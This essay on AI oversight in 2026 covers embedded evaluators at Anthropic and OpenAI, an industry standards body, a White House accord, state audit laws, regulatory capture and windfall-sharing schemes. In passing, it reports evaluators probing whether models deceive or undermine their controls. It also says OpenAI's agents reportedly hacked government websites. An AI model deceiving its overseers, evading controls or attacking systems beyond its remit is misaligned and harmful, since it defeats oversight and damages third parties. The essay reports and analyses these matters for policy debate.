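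In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed officials what the model could do and told them who the first partners were. Elected politicians could at least answer for that choice, though people outside the government still couldn't see who had been left out. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse the request.

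### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups have tested AI models for years, usually on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated a version of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. In September Altman said OpenAI would match Amodei's promise to give evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outside evaluation. Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions, but it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude. To do this, they need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't hold shares in the company.

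Six employees of the outside evaluator METR now have Anthropic computers, desks in its offices, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

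OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether the company's tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six is looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

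Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, one of the assessors, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI won't confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet,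 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Von Arx is right that the restrictions matter, because an employee who has noticed something alarming may not want the company to know she is talking about it. Still, the terms are much better than those METR accepted in June. An evaluator that can publish an unfavourable finding, or at least say that the company blocked publication, gives voters and legislators something to act on, but can't make the company change anything.

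### A standards body, an accord and the law

In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most capable models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked on a version called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), but they decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

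That leaves out the legal backing that makes FINRA work. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells shares to the American public to join FINRA, which can fine brokers or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave.

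The White House accord that President Trump and senior executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September isn't binding either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent directors oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that, under the accord, these steps might later become law.

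CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The deadlines help because a journalist can now check whether a company has hired its auditor, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

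Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, joined several governments on 9 November in a declaration backing independent assessments and ways to interrupt a model that goes wrong. The French presidency's announcement of the declaration included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Illinois, by contrast, legally requires outside audits of the largest developers. Unlike the accord, which is only a promise, a statute is legally binding, and a company's directors can't repeal it when it becomes expensive. California's law on the most capable models requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is little for a company that raised $81.3 billion when it listed, but a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over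 documents it would rather keep private.

| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | What happens if a developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators can complain publicly |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by three companies | Not settled, but no law requires membership |
| White House accord | Signed, with auditors due by 31 December | Embarrassment, and perhaps political pressure |
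| State laws | Enacted in Illinois, California and elsewhere | The state can enforce them |

State laws have limits too. An auditor can do a poor job, and a legislature may define the wrong risks or take years to correct a mistake. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against what it called excessive state regulation of AI. A voluntary programme can start within weeks and change as people learn, so it may make sense to try methods voluntarily and then require the ones that work.

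### Capture and expertise

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Critics think developers are trying to do this before the federal government has written any serious rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, observes in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies want to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and aren't asking for more oversight from the agency.

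Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses his large American competitors of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. OpenAI could afford expensive tests more easily than a small company could. The worry is reasonable, though a rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect most small companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break competition law, as Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, points out. Customers could not easily tell whether the agreement was meant to improve safety or to keep prices high.

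Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Los Angeles Times that talk of caution uses up political will that could have produced something better. The companies reject this. Anthropic says it has asked for regulation for several years, and OpenAI points to its pause in training. The companies have also lobbied for different things, which makes it harder for the industry to capture its regulators. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February to one that supports regulation.

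The main reply to the capture objection is that only developers know enough to write good rules. Hassabis wants industry to pay for most of the standards body because the body will need very good engineers and a lot of computing power. Governments can't easily match the salaries such engineers earn, and rules may be out of date within months. Even Ramos, who opposes an industry-run body, says officials would need massive expertise to assess a model in the 30 days or less that Trump's June order gives them.

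Regulators in other industries have also relied on the companies they oversee for expertise. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, because they knew the aircraft best. The regulator never fully understood a new flight control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers had the expertise, but some worked under managers who wanted the aircraft approved on schedule.

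The events of 2026 also suggest that developers aren't the only ones with expertise. METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed in its own systems, and Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. These groups lacked access and authority, but a law could give them both.

A law could also change who picks the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random half of the factories, they assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and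 the factories then polluted less. AI is harder to measure than factory pollution, and only a few groups could do the work. But developers could pay into a fund and let a public body assign METR to one company and Apollo to another. The same experts would then do the audits, but developers would not choose their own auditors.

### Plans for sharing the gains

A developer that did much of the world's work would also collect much of the world's income. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at the University of Oxford, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, measured as a share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per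 cent, and half of anything above that.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and Corrin's profits are 2 per cent of it, or $2.4 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, about $11 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. It pays about $251 billion in total, roughly a tenth of its profits. Signing is attractive because it costs almost nothing today, since hardly any company expects to earn that much. This also makes the promise fragile, because payment is due only when the company has become extremely powerful.

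No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause, but OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who had put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AI companies. The nonprofit instead received its stake of about a quarter, which pays something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. That may well be better for the public in most futures, but it is worse if one company earns more than anyone imagined, which is the outcome the cap was meant to address.

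Other promises depend on individuals. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would come to about $16 billion each at the offer price. They would choose the recipients, and people who lost their jobs to Claude would have no claim on the money.

Developers have also proposed taxes on themselves. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman suggested that large companies each year give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value to a fund owned by all American adults. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, it would contribute $50 billion a year, a little under $200 per adult. Amodei suggested in 2025 that the government might take around 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models and redistribute it. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings.

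*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the proposals that hand out ownership. The ability to work is spread fairly evenly, since everyone has one brain, but a small minority owns most of the capital. If AI can do all essential work, software becomes plentiful and the supply of chips and robots limits production, so most income goes to whoever owns those machines. Growiec and colleagues conclude that governments could achieve a lasting reduction in inequality by giving everyone capital, or by taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income. By this reasoning, a levy on the use of models would help for a while, but a share in the data centres and robots would be worth more later.

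A tax is more likely to last than a pledge, because a government can collect it even if the company changes its mind. But the government has to want to collect it, and the company has to be unable to defy the government. An American wealth fund would pay Americans, so people in other countries would need something else. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to inequality within a country whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains, because the country's people receive nothing either way. If Corrin's systems replaced call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippine government could tax what Corrin sold there, provided it could manage without Corrin's AI if the company threatened to leave.
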